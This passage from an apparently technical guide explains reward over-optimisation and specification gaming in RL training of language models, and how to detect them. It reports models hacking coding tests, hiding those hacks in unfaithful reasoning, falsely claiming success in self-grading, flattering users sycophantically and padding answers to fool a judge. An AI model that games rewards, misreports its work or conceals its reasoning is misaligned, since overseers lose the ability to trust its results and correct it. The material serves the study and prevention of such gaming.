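where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the score returns to its starting value at e times that distance. In terms of KL, the policy loses everything it gained at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. If the gold score peaked at 10 nats, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about 74. The formula does not hold very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

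The gold score declined less with larger proxies and more training data. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL as the smaller one. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score followed the same curve as a function of KL, but the policy stopped earlier on it. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. It reached similar scores at a much smaller KL than reinforcement learning did. The same KL can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation, and they advise against using it to compare methods.

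Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes this decline from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy earns a high proxy score on new prompts too. Testing the policy on unseen tasks won't reveal the decline if the same reward model does the scoring.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the law's formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies theoretically how the location of the peak depends on the number of human comparisons. Both papers concern preferences, and Gao and colleagues fitted the original law to learned reward models, using another learned model as the ground truth.

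### Rule-based rewards

When a program checks the answers, there is less reason to expect true performance to rise and then fall smoothly as KL divergence grows. A learned reward model's error grows as outputs move away from its training data, but a fixed program makes errors on particular outputs, which may be very close to what the starting model produces or far from it.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows how such errors can be counted. It turned a written policy into code that gives the exact reward for every output, then built seven faulty versions. One version, missing a single rule, gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible contexts. In every replication run, training on another faulty version led to lower true reward than in a control trained on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. This is good evidence that training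 on rule-based rewards can also lower true reward, but it does not establish a law relating the loss to KL.

A pass-or-fail check also gives a genuine solution and a successful cheat the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours the cheat anyway. Because the rewards are equal, the formula for π* under a KL penalty multiplies both outputs' probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the reference model. If the reference model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts and passes the check by cheating in 3%, the best policy with a small β cheats in about 75% of its attempts.

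Lambert concludes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and gives this as one reason the KL penalty now plays a smaller role. That may be true of a typical mathematics checker, but it depends on how good the checker is. Lambert also notes in a lecture on over-optimisation that models exploit graders and test programs in current large-scale training.

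Comparing particular outputs may also be more informative than the total KL. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares OLMo 3 models before and after training with rule-based rewards. It measures how probable their responses are under the earlier model, given only the user's request. A response can satisfy a rule about wording or length while becoming an improbable answer to the request.

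### When a small divergence permits a large error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can provide no protection against specification gaming, even though a policy close to the starting model should behave much like it. In the paper, the reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error.

The key factor is how quickly very large errors become rare. Under a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal or exponential, their probability falls at least exponentially. Under a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

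The proof slightly raises the probability that the policy produces an output with a reward above t, to 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, however large t is. The table compares the KL divergence this change requires for two reward distributions under the starting model: a heavy tail, where the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and an exponential tail, where it does so with probability e^−t.

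| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same increase in reward with less and less drift from the starting model. If the heavy tail comes from error in the reward and the true value is light-tailed, the true value of the policy's outputs approaches that of the starting model's outputs as the KL divergence approaches zero. The policy can then earn a very high reward with a KL divergence close to zero, all of it from rare outputs that exploit the error.

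The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit.

In tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found none that would support the low-KL strategy. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rarer ones that would support the strategy.

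Light-tailed error alone would not explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' results. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error was not independent of value, because outputs with a large error may also tend to have low value. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of value but varies only among mediocre outputs. Selecting for a very high reward then selects mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

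Most rule-based rewards have an upper limit, which prevents the catastrophic case. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to √(KL/2). The average reward can therefore rise by at most about 0.07 at a divergence of 0.01 nats, and by at most about 0.9, nearly the whole range, at 1.6 nats.

### A shortcut the penalty barely touches

A policy can adopt a common shortcut with little drift from the reference model, as the invented server agent shows. Suppose the agent repairs 10% of the faults it attempts, and the reference model already stops at once in 20% of episodes. A policy that always stops at once has a KL divergence from the reference model of ln(1/0.2) = ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. If the agent writes 200 tokens before it stops, that averages about 0.008 nats per token.

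The agent gains 0.45 in reward for each attempt it gives up, or 0.36 averaged over all episodes, because a fifth of them already involved no attempt. At β = 0.04, the penalty is about 0.06, which offsets only a small part of that gain. If the success rate stays at 10% and the agent can choose only whether to attempt a repair, the formula for π* gives the following shares.

| Coefficient β | Episodes in which the best policy stops at once |
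|---|---|
| No training | 20% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 99.995% |

GRPO may weaken the KL penalty further. When the code adds the KL term to the loss separately, it divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but doesn't scale the KL term. In a group with one immediate stop and three wrong fixes, the standard deviation is about 0.26, so the division makes the difference in reward almost four times as large.

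The penalty works better against shortcuts that the starting model hardly ever takes. Always taking a shortcut with a starting probability of one in a million would produce a divergence of 13.8 nats. At the same β, the penalty would be 0.55, which is more than the 0.36 the agent gains by always stopping. But the penalty depends only on how rare the behaviour was in the starting model, so it is just as high for an equally rare correct repair.

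The direction of the divergence also matters. The usual direction, from the policy to the reference model, penalizes outputs that the reference model would rarely produce, but barely penalizes the policy for abandoning things that the reference model often did. However rarely the agent attempts its tasks, this divergence never exceeds 1.6 nats. Its pull back toward attempting them also fades as attempts disappear, an effect Che and colleagues showed for abstention. In the opposite direction, the divergence would be about 5 nats once the agent attempted only 0.1% of its tasks, and would grow without limit as attempts disappeared.

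Gao and colleagues had already noted that very small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

### Gaming the estimate

In some runs the policy earns reward from the KL term itself. True KL divergence cannot be negative, but k1 can. If the code computes the total reward as

R = r − β·KL

then a negative estimate adds to the reward. Hugging Face warns that exploiting this can be much easier than learning the task.

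The estimate is correct on average only if the tokens come from the policy's own distribution, and some generation settings break this condition. Top-k sampling, for example, draws only from the k most probable tokens. If the policy spreads its probability more evenly than the reference model does, each of these tokens can be less probable than it was under the reference model. The sampler still draws them, so their log-ratios are negative.

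A minimum length has a similar effect, because the generation code ignores the token that ends the text until the output is long enough. Suppose that the reference model gives the end token a probability of 10% at each step and the policy raises this to 90%. The code blocks the end token, so the text looks the same as before, but every other token is now nine times less probable under the policy. Each sampled token contributes ln(1/9), or about −2.2, to the estimate. Over 30 tokens this comes to −66, and at β = 0.04 it adds 2.6 to the reward, more than twice what the server agent earns for a correct repair. The true divergence is meanwhile large and positive, at about 1.8 nats per token. (The wording in Hugging Face's FAQ has the policy lowering the probability of the end token, but that would raise the estimate.)

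Hugging Face advises sampling from the full distribution during training, without a top-k limit or a minimum length. Switching to k3 removes the bonus, since k3 is never negative, but it can also hide the fault. In the same example, k3 would be 5.8 per token instead of 1.8. The documentation for TorchRL, a PyTorch library, states that when tokens come from any source other than the full distribution, k3 is still non-negative but no longer estimates a KL divergence.

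A negative KL estimate does not prove exploitation. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the simple sampling estimate varies so much that it can be negative by chance. These estimates should still scatter around the true divergence, which is never negative, so an average that stays below zero over many batches points to a fault in the sampling or the calculation.

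### Reward hacking under a KL penalty

The clearest recent evidence on whether a KL penalty prevents gaming comes from two sets of experiments at UK AISI. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reproduced an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. The experiments used open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and trained them with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The coding environment had three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. A model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for formatting its reasoning correctly.

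In the main experiments, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. The team logged KL divergence alongside the rate of hacking and trained each of four models with the KL penalty weight, β, set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to hack under most of these settings, so the penalty did not reliably prevent hacking. A wider comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, with β up to 0.1, found that hacking developed more slowly when β was higher.

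Removing the penalty did not guarantee hacking either. In another experiment, the models learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents instead of the prompt, with β = 0 throughout. With two seeds each, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Unexpectedly, the penalty made the models' written reasoning less faithful, meaning that it matched the submitted code less often. With β = 0, the Olmo 32B model tended to discuss the hack before using it. With β = 0.02, it more often wrote as though it were trying to solve the problem and then submitted a hack. Golechha and colleagues had only a few runs to compare at first, so they repeated the experiment in June with three seeds. The runs with a penalty were consistently less faithful. With Qwen-2.5-32B, tested on a single seed, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all of it was with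 the penalty.

The KL penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss. The team favors the explanation that these hacks were simple enough to carry out without reasoning. If so, the task reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, and even a weak penalty could return the reasoning to the style of the starting model. Two further runs support this. In one, applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. In the other, deducting 0.5 points for unfaithfulness almost eliminated it, even though passing the tests earned 4 points.

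When the team measured the KL of the reasoning and the code separately, the reasoning's KL was much lower in the unfaithful run. The low KL was a sign that the model had stopped mentioning the hack in its reasoning while still using it. A developer who relied on the reasoning to detect cheating would have had more trouble catching the model with the lower KL. The result may not extend to hacks that the model has to work out, since the experiments used three simple exploits that worked on every problem.

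### Reading a rise, a plateau and a spike

A rising KL shows that the policy's outputs are becoming less typical of the starting model, but not whether they are better. In a run with a learned reward model, a long rise is a good reason to test earlier checkpoints, because the true reward may already have peaked. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a second, independent score.

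When the KL levels off, the policy is staying at about the same distance from the starting model, though it may still be changing. This may be because the task is solved, the penalty is balancing the reward, or the episodes in each group have become too similar to learn from. A server agent that always stops would level off at 1.6 nats. The KL of the failed summarisation run also ended up low and stable, so a low, stable KL doesn't show that a run is healthy.

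A sudden spike usually indicates a fault. Lambert says that a very large KL generally means a bug or a broken model, and Li and colleagues' diverging run fits that description. But a single token can also cause a spike in k3. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.0001 and the reference model gives 0.1, then r = 1,000 and k3 is about 992. In a 200-token episode, that token adds about 5 to the average. The median over tokens would hardly move, but it would rise sharply if the model had begun to produce nonsense throughout.

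## Why a gamed run can look healthy, and which measurements tell the difference

Developers usually follow a training run by its reward curve. The curve plots the scores that the grading code assigns to episodes, so it rises whether the model is getting better at the task or learning to exploit an error in that code.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports five GRPO runs with different seeds. On test problems, the share of answers that a faulty checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% on average, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. By the end, about 98% of the accepted answers were wrong. The speed of this change is unrepresentative because the runs were very short, at 320 sampled answers each, and began from a model that already got many wrong answers past the checker. However, the direction of the change was the same in all five runs.

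### One model, several scores

A small experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, shows how much the judgment of a run can depend on how it is measured. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 problems, using one seed per reward, and asked the model to put its final answer between tags.

| Training reward | Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags present | Answer tags present | 43.8% | 100% |
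| Answer tags present | Last number in the output is correct | 22.8% | 2.5% |
| Correct number anywhere in the output | Correct number anywhere in the output | 37.7% | 49.8% |
| Correct number anywhere in the output | Answer tags present | 39.0% | 6.2% |
| Last number is correct | Last number, sampled outputs | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| Last number is correct | Language-model judge, most probable output | 46.0% | 32.0% |

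The run that rewarded only tags succeeded completely by its own measure but lost almost all its accuracy. The run that accepted the correct number anywhere improved by 12 points on its own measure, but a scorer that read only the tags could have marked at most 6.2% of its outputs correct. The improvement was probably real, because the share of outputs whose last number was correct also rose, from 25.8% to 33.5%.

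The last two rows disagree partly because the model generated its answers differently. It sampled each token according to its probabilities during training, but always took the most probable token in the final test. The experimenter suggests that GRPO improved the average sample without protecting the most probable answer. With 50 test problems, the fall from 46% to 32% is a difference of seven problems, so it could also be chance.

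A fourth run weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, and both improved. This suggests that the format credit caused harm in the first run because nothing else earned a reward.

The experimenter also checked the three scoring rules against a language model's reading of 500 outputs. About 30% of the outputs that passed the "anywhere" rule had a wrong final answer, often because the correct number appeared in the working. The tag rule missed 69% of the correct answers, while the last-number rule missed 9%, and few of the answers it accepted were wrong. An audit like this describes one model at one time, so developers need to repeat it as the model changes. After training on format, for instance, the tag rule would miss far fewer answers.

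### A lower reward and a better agent

In *Teaching an LLM to Explore*, Alshehri (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by choosing which of about ten documents to open. Two of the documents contained the evidence. The basic reward was the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Run | Reward | Training reward | F1 on 200 new questions | Exact answers |
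|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1, plus 0.2 per relevant document opened | 0.108 | 0.123 | 1.0% |
| 2 | F1 only | 0.067 | 0.154 | 6.5% |
| 3 | F1, with zero for status messages, and a new prompt | 0.056 | 0.172 | 8.5% |

The three runs' training rewards are on different scales, and a bonus of up to 0.4 raises the average in run 1 even if the answers are no better. This may explain what Alshehri calls a paradox, that the run with the lowest training reward produced the best model. Stronger evidence of gaming comes from within run 1, where the average reward rose from 0.08 to 0.20 during training but the final F1 was below the starting model's 0.152.

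After run 2, Alshehri read some of the agent's answers and found that about half were status messages, such as one saying it had opened a certain document. The agent had often opened the right documents but then failed to answer. An average F1 score cannot distinguish this failure from not knowing the answer, and the two need different remedies.

Run 3 scored status messages as zero and added a prompt that told the agent not to write them. The prompt is more likely than the scoring change to have caused the improvement, because status messages share almost no words with the correct answer and so had already scored about zero. There was only one run per reward, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

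### A judge that preferred headings

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in one of 16 runs. That run trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and GPT-4o graded each answer against the correct one. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not in the training data. Around step 400, the graded accuracy on SimpleQA began to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

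On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. Su treats this sample as the cleaner measurement and doesn't explain why it is so far below 95%. The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and made-up sections of "key context". The questions were new to the model, but the grader had the same bias in training and testing.

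Su graded the same answers five times and got SimpleQA scores between 32.0% and 34.0%. Repeated grading can rule out random error in a judge, but it can't detect a consistent bias, which gives the same result every time.

To test for that bias, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to several models' answers without changing their content, then graded them again. The other models' scores rose by 7 to 13 points. The suspect model's score rose by 10 points on SimpleQA and fell by 4 on HotpotQA. When a different model did the reformatting, the suspect model's scores fell on both, while the others' rose by 12 to 17 points. This is good evidence that the judge scored answers higher for being structured. It would be stronger if Su had also checked the reformatted answers against the correct ones, since a capable model may correct a mistake while reformatting.

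Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has not seen the behaviour again. Since it had occurred in only one of 16 runs, its absence is weaker evidence that the new prompt prevents it than it may seem.

### Evaluations with the same weakness as the reward

Gaming can also spread while a model's real performance holds steady. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four environments, each with a deliberate loophole (described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*). In one, the model answered a question and reported whether its answer was correct, but the training code seldom checked the report. The models learned to claim success whether or not the answer was correct. In another, they learned to refuse harmful requests written in the style of a test but comply with those in a different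 style. The other two loopholes were a summary score based on word overlap and an editable score field in a file the model submitted.

The models often learned the exploits, while their ordinary task scores sometimes stayed the same or improved. In the self-grading environment, for example, a model can give more accurate answers while reporting on them less honestly, and a measure of accuracy covers only the answers. Held-out success is therefore a good test for a shortcut that replaces doing the task, but it can miss one that the model uses while still doing the task.

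OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure in a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more likely to flatter and agree with users, even when they expressed anger or were considering something impulsive. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

Training for the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

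None of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy. The user trial was not an independent check either, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, that bias raises both the training reward and the trial result. Tracking KL divergence might not have helped much, because a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little effect on the overall KL, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking.

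### Falling variation and the Echo Trap

Developers also track statistics that do not depend on whether the reward is right, such as how much rewards vary and how large the updates are. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined these statistics in agents that act over several turns. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three simple tasks: Bandit, a choice between uncertain rewards; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; and Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop.

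On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved and then collapsed. Early in Bandit training, they reasoned about the options in varied ways, but later they repeated the same phrases. The researchers call this an Echo Trap. In their account, training reinforces phrases that happened to accompany a reward, and the model then generates more training data with those phrases.

In some runs, the standard deviation of the rewards gave early warning by falling before the average reward did. In training on Frozen Lake with Proximal Policy Optimization, it fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, it reached its lowest point around step 70, and the reward peaked at step 120. On Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, which left no time to react. Spikes in the gradient came late, at step 170 on Bandit and step 110 on Sokoban, and the runs were unlikely to recover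 afterward.

*What Broke & Why* says that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. The Frozen Lake and Bandit runs fit this range, but Sokoban and the slide-making agent do not. The slide-making agent's rewards still varied widely after it had stopped finishing presentations.

A low standard deviation is also ambiguous. If the reward is either 0 or 1 and the success rate is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.22 at both 5% and 95% success. On Frozen Lake, the agent was performing almost perfectly when the standard deviation dropped. Developers therefore need to read it together with a trustworthy measure of success.

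Entropy is also hard to interpret, although *What Broke & Why* calls it the most predictive of the usual charts. The *RAGEN* experiments suggest that entropy declines steadily when an agent is learning well, and that a rapid rise or erratic movement often accompanies collapse. But entropy can also decline during a collapse, so the early-warning rule from the Dark Room experiments combined a decline with two other conditions.

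An Echo Trap is not a clear case of specification gaming, because the average reward eventually falls and the final policy does poorly even on the written objective. This drop also makes the problem easier to notice than one that leaves the reward high.

### Template collapse, where entropy stays high

A model's reasoning can become repetitive without any fall in the entropy that developers usually measure. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning the model writes, the total variety of the reasoning has two components:

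H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X), which entropy charts track, measures how much the reasoning varies for a single input. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

Suppose the invented server agent faces four equally common faults. At first it reasons about the details of each fault, in one of four equally likely wordings. Later it picks one of four general-purpose texts at random, whatever the fault.

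| | Total variety | Dependence on the fault | Variety for one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the fault | 2.77 nats | 1.39 nats | 1.39 nats |
| General-purpose texts | 1.39 nats | 0 | 1.39 nats |

A chart of entropy would show 1.39 throughout, although the agent's reasoning no longer has any connection to the fault.

Mutual information is impractical to calculate exactly for long texts, so the researchers use a retrieval test. They take a batch of P prompts and the reasoning that the model wrote for each. For every piece of reasoning, they calculate the probability that the model assigns to it after each of the P prompts, and pick the prompt that gives the highest probability. The score is the share of cases in which this is the prompt the reasoning was written for. If the reasoning has become independent of the input, the score falls to chance, which is 1/P, or about 1.6% for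 64 prompts.

In experiments mainly on Qwen2.5-3B, the retrieval score fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filters, the best of the researchers' mutual-information measures had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Correlations as close to zero as entropy's mostly indicate that it is uninformative, although the researchers conclude that higher entropy goes with lower task success. The correlation of 0.39 is only moderate, and too weak to judge a single run by.

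The researchers trace the collapse to prompts on which every episode earns a similar reward. On these prompts, the task gradient is weak, and the KL penalty and entropy bonus outweigh it. Measured separately, the task gradient grew with the variation in reward, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed flat. The researchers also ranked the prompts by this variation, split them into quarters, and trained a separate model on each. Success and the retrieval score both declined as the variation decreased. This explanation applies less well to the many recipes that use neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, because only random noise could then dominate the updates.

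The retrieval test covers only the written reasoning, so a model that copied the details of each fault into its reasoning and then applied the same fix every time would do well on it. Conversely, a fixed template may be good enough for an easy task. The reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments where the researchers tracked its length, but a model that has learned to work efficiently writes less too.

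### What each shortcut does to the metrics

The table combines evidence from this section and earlier ones. M marks an entry measured in at least one run, and I marks one inferred from how the reward and training algorithm work.

| Metric | Doing nothing | Collecting format credit | Repeating rewarded steps | Fooling a judge or checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Rises toward the value of inaction (M) | Rises quickly, then levels off (M) | Rises or falls, depending on the size of the bonus (I) | Rises, sometimes abruptly (M) |
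| Parts of the reward | Penalties shrink and task reward disappears (I) | Format rises while accuracy stalls or falls (M) | Bonuses rise and task reward falls (I) | No sign if the judge supplies the whole reward (I) |
| Variance within groups | Falls, possibly late (I) | Falls once format is nearly perfect (I) | Falls as successes disappear (I) | Rises as the trick spreads, then falls (I) |
| Entropy | Falls (I) | No reliable sign (I) | Falls (M) | No reliable sign (I) |
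| KL divergence | Rises a little, then levels off (I) | Rises, as in normal learning (I) | Rises, as in normal learning (I) | Rises, as in normal learning (I) |
| Length | Short after an immediate stop (I), at the limit with a repeated safe call (M) | No reliable sign (I) | Rises toward the limit (M) | Answers grow longer in one run (M) |
| Tool calls | Almost none, or all to one tool (M) | No reliable sign (I) | Rewarded calls become more frequent (M) | No reliable sign (I) |
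| Held-out success, independently scored | Falls to zero (M) | Rises early in one study, collapses in another (M) | Falls to zero (M) | Stays flat or falls (M) |

Each measured entry rests on only a few runs, often with a single seed. The runs showing inaction come from the slide agent and the 27-billion-parameter models that stopped using tools, and those showing repeated steps come from the students' program-repair controller and the Dark Room agents. The rows for variance, entropy and KL contain the most inferences, because few studies of a known shortcut report these values alongside an independent measure of success.

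### Gaming or a broken optimiser

Some runs fail because the training algorithm damages the model, not because the reward favours the wrong behaviour. A developer who confuses the two causes may spend weeks rewriting a sound reward, or may stabilise a run in which the model is learning to game the reward.

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a breakdown involving control tokens, the markers that separate a tool call from ordinary text or end the model's turn. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 300 questions that required several tool calls. At first the model kept tool calls and ordinary replies apart. Then stray markers began to appear in its replies, and eventually it produced little more than the marker that opens a tool call followed by the one that ends the turn. The reward dropped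 suddenly, and the KL divergence spiked and stayed high. Qwen3-1.7B had a milder form of the problem.

The model had not entirely lost the ability to use tools. When Hao and colleagues tested it with a different prompt format, its performance was relatively stable, which suggests the confusion was tied to the markers of the training format. The breakdown did not increase the reward as written, so it was not gaming.

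Malformed tool calls can also spread because they earn higher reward, as they did in the Maco-RL run. A developer can tell the two causes apart by checking the advantages of episodes with malformed calls. If these episodes regularly score above their group's average, the reward is reinforcing the malformed calls. If they score below it and still become more common, the cause is probably the optimiser or something that similar actions share inside the model.

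Likelihood displacement is harder to notice because the reward keeps rising for a while. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports it in agents that answer questions with a search engine. GRPO should make correct episodes more probable. In one run examined closely, their probability was flat at first, then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120, even though the reward was rising and the gradients looked stable. After step 120, the probability dropped quickly, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed.

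Deng and colleagues attribute this to actions shared by correct and incorrect episodes. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect episodes began with a search that retrieved the right documents. Training on each of these failures made that good first search less likely. The effect grew stronger as the model became less confident, because unlikely tokens in failed episodes produce larger gradients.

Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, while answer length and the share of valid searches barely changed. A developer could detect the problem earlier by logging the average log-probability of correct episodes, which the training code already computes. If that average fell while reward rose, it would suggest a problem with the optimiser, but it would not rule out gaming, because "correct" here means only that the episode passed the check.

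### Checks that can expose gaming

The most useful single check is to measure success on new tasks with something other than the training reward. The scoring can be simple. Su showed that the judge had been fooled by searching each response for the correct answer. This crude method misses valid paraphrases, but adding headings to a response doesn't raise its score.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) expresses the comparison as the ratio of progress on held-out tasks to progress on the training reward. A ratio near 1 indicates a healthy run. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a group size of 16, the ratio stayed near 1 over the middle 80% of training. For two other models with a group size of four, it remained below 1 throughout. The paper treats a low ratio as a sign of reward hacking, but ordinary overfitting would also lower the ratio. And if the same faulty function scores both the training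 and held-out tasks, a gamed run would have a ratio near 1.

Trivial agents, such as the one that did nothing on tau-bench, also make good reference points. Alshehri compared three trained agents with a simple program that opened the document whose title best matched the question and gave that title as its answer. The program reached an F1 of 0.246, well above all three agents. It did well partly because many correct answers in the dataset are titles of Wikipedia articles, but its result is still useful context for interpreting a score of 0.172.

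Reading episodes is the best way to find a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Alshehri recommends reading 20 outputs, which is enough when half of them share the same fault. But if a shortcut appears in 1% of episodes, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about 300. Reading the highest-scoring episodes first should be more efficient, since training reinforces those most. Reading also has to continue during the run, because *SimHack* found that with the same starting model, a different learning rate, task order or number of episodes could greatly change how hacking developed.

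Another approach is to put known loopholes into the environment so that a program can record each use. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a simulated file system to 21 text games. Depending on the game, it contained a hidden solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's instructions. They tested 12 existing models and flagged each three-game series in which a model used a loophole at least once. On average, they flagged 17.2% of series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

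For most models, hacking became more common as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding it reduced the rate but not to zero. Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won without hacking, which separates skill from hacking. This figure may somewhat overstate skill, because if models tend to hack when a game is going badly, the games without hacking are the easier ones.

The method gives exact counts without a human or language model as judge, but it covers only the planted loopholes. A model's rate on one type of loophole is also weak evidence about its rate on the others. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of cases but used the hidden solution in 10%. The tests used finished models, but the same kind of environment could be used during training. EleutherAI's paired checkers are a version of this idea.

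When the reward comes from a judge, a developer can test the judge itself. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes evaluator stress tests, which alter the model's outputs during training and measure how the score responds. Some alterations change only the format, and others damage the meaning. If the judge is sound, the score should hardly change when only the format is altered, but change a lot when the meaning is damaged. Su's reformatting experiment amounts to the format half of such a test.

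General-purpose detectors are less well established for language models. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six for video games, simulated robots and other conventional environments. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking. But the detector for specification gaming compares the written reward with a measurement of the true objective, which is usually missing.

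Researchers have also looked for signs of gaming inside the model using probes, which are simple classifiers that read its internal activations. One experimenter tested probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B as it learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions. A bug planted in the checker made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this bug by itself. The experimenter then used harder expressions and added the wrong value to the prompt as a hint, along with an example of copying it. After about five training steps, the model copied the hint in every case.

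The probe separated copied from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Comparing the answer with the hint separated them perfectly and needed no access to the model's internals. The probe scored 0.565 before the model began writing, when a warning would have been most useful. The experimenter then required visible working, hoping to produce a better-disguised hack, but the model learned to do the arithmetic honestly, so the probe had no hidden shortcut to find. The experiment used one tiny model and one seed, so it mainly shows that developers should try a simple check of the output first.

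Internal measurements may be more useful when the output looks normal. In several models, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found an activation direction associated with the concept of a shortcut that tracked hacking closely throughout training. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a score that rises when a model needs less of its reasoning to earn the reward. In GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the score rose sharply when the model began to exploit a loophole and fell in a run without hacking. Such a score could help detect hacks that the written reasoning does not mention, like those in UK AISI's experiments. It could also raise false alarms on tasks that have become easy for the model, since those also need little reasoning.

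## Changing the reward or the training to close a shortcut

A developer who has found a shortcut can change the reward so that the shortcut no longer earns it, penalise or discard the episodes that use the shortcut during training, or change the data that the model learned from before reinforcement learning began. Any of these fixes changes which of the remaining behaviours earns the most reward, so it can open a new shortcut.

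### Paying for format only with a correct result

Gating makes one part of a reward conditional on another. In the invented server example, the agent would receive its 0.1 for well-formed output only if it also repaired the fault. Four wrong fixes with five tool calls each would then all score −0.6, so every advantage in the group would be zero. Without the gate, format alone determined the direction of that group's update.

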